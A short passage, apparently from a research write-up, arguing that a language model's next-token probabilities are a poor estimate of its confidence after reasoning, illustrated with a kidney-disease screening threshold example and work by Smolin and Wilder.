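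Drift makes it harder to connect this evidence with token probabilities, which Smolin and Wilder did not record. Before any reasoning, a model may give "yes" a probability of 0.7 as the next token, but the belief that later guides its decision may be 0.4 in one run and 0.9 in another. After the reasoning, a model that is 15% sure a patient has kidney disease may have just written that 15% is above the 10% threshold. It should then be almost certain to write "screen", so that token's probability would be a very bad estimate of the model's confidence that the patient is ill.
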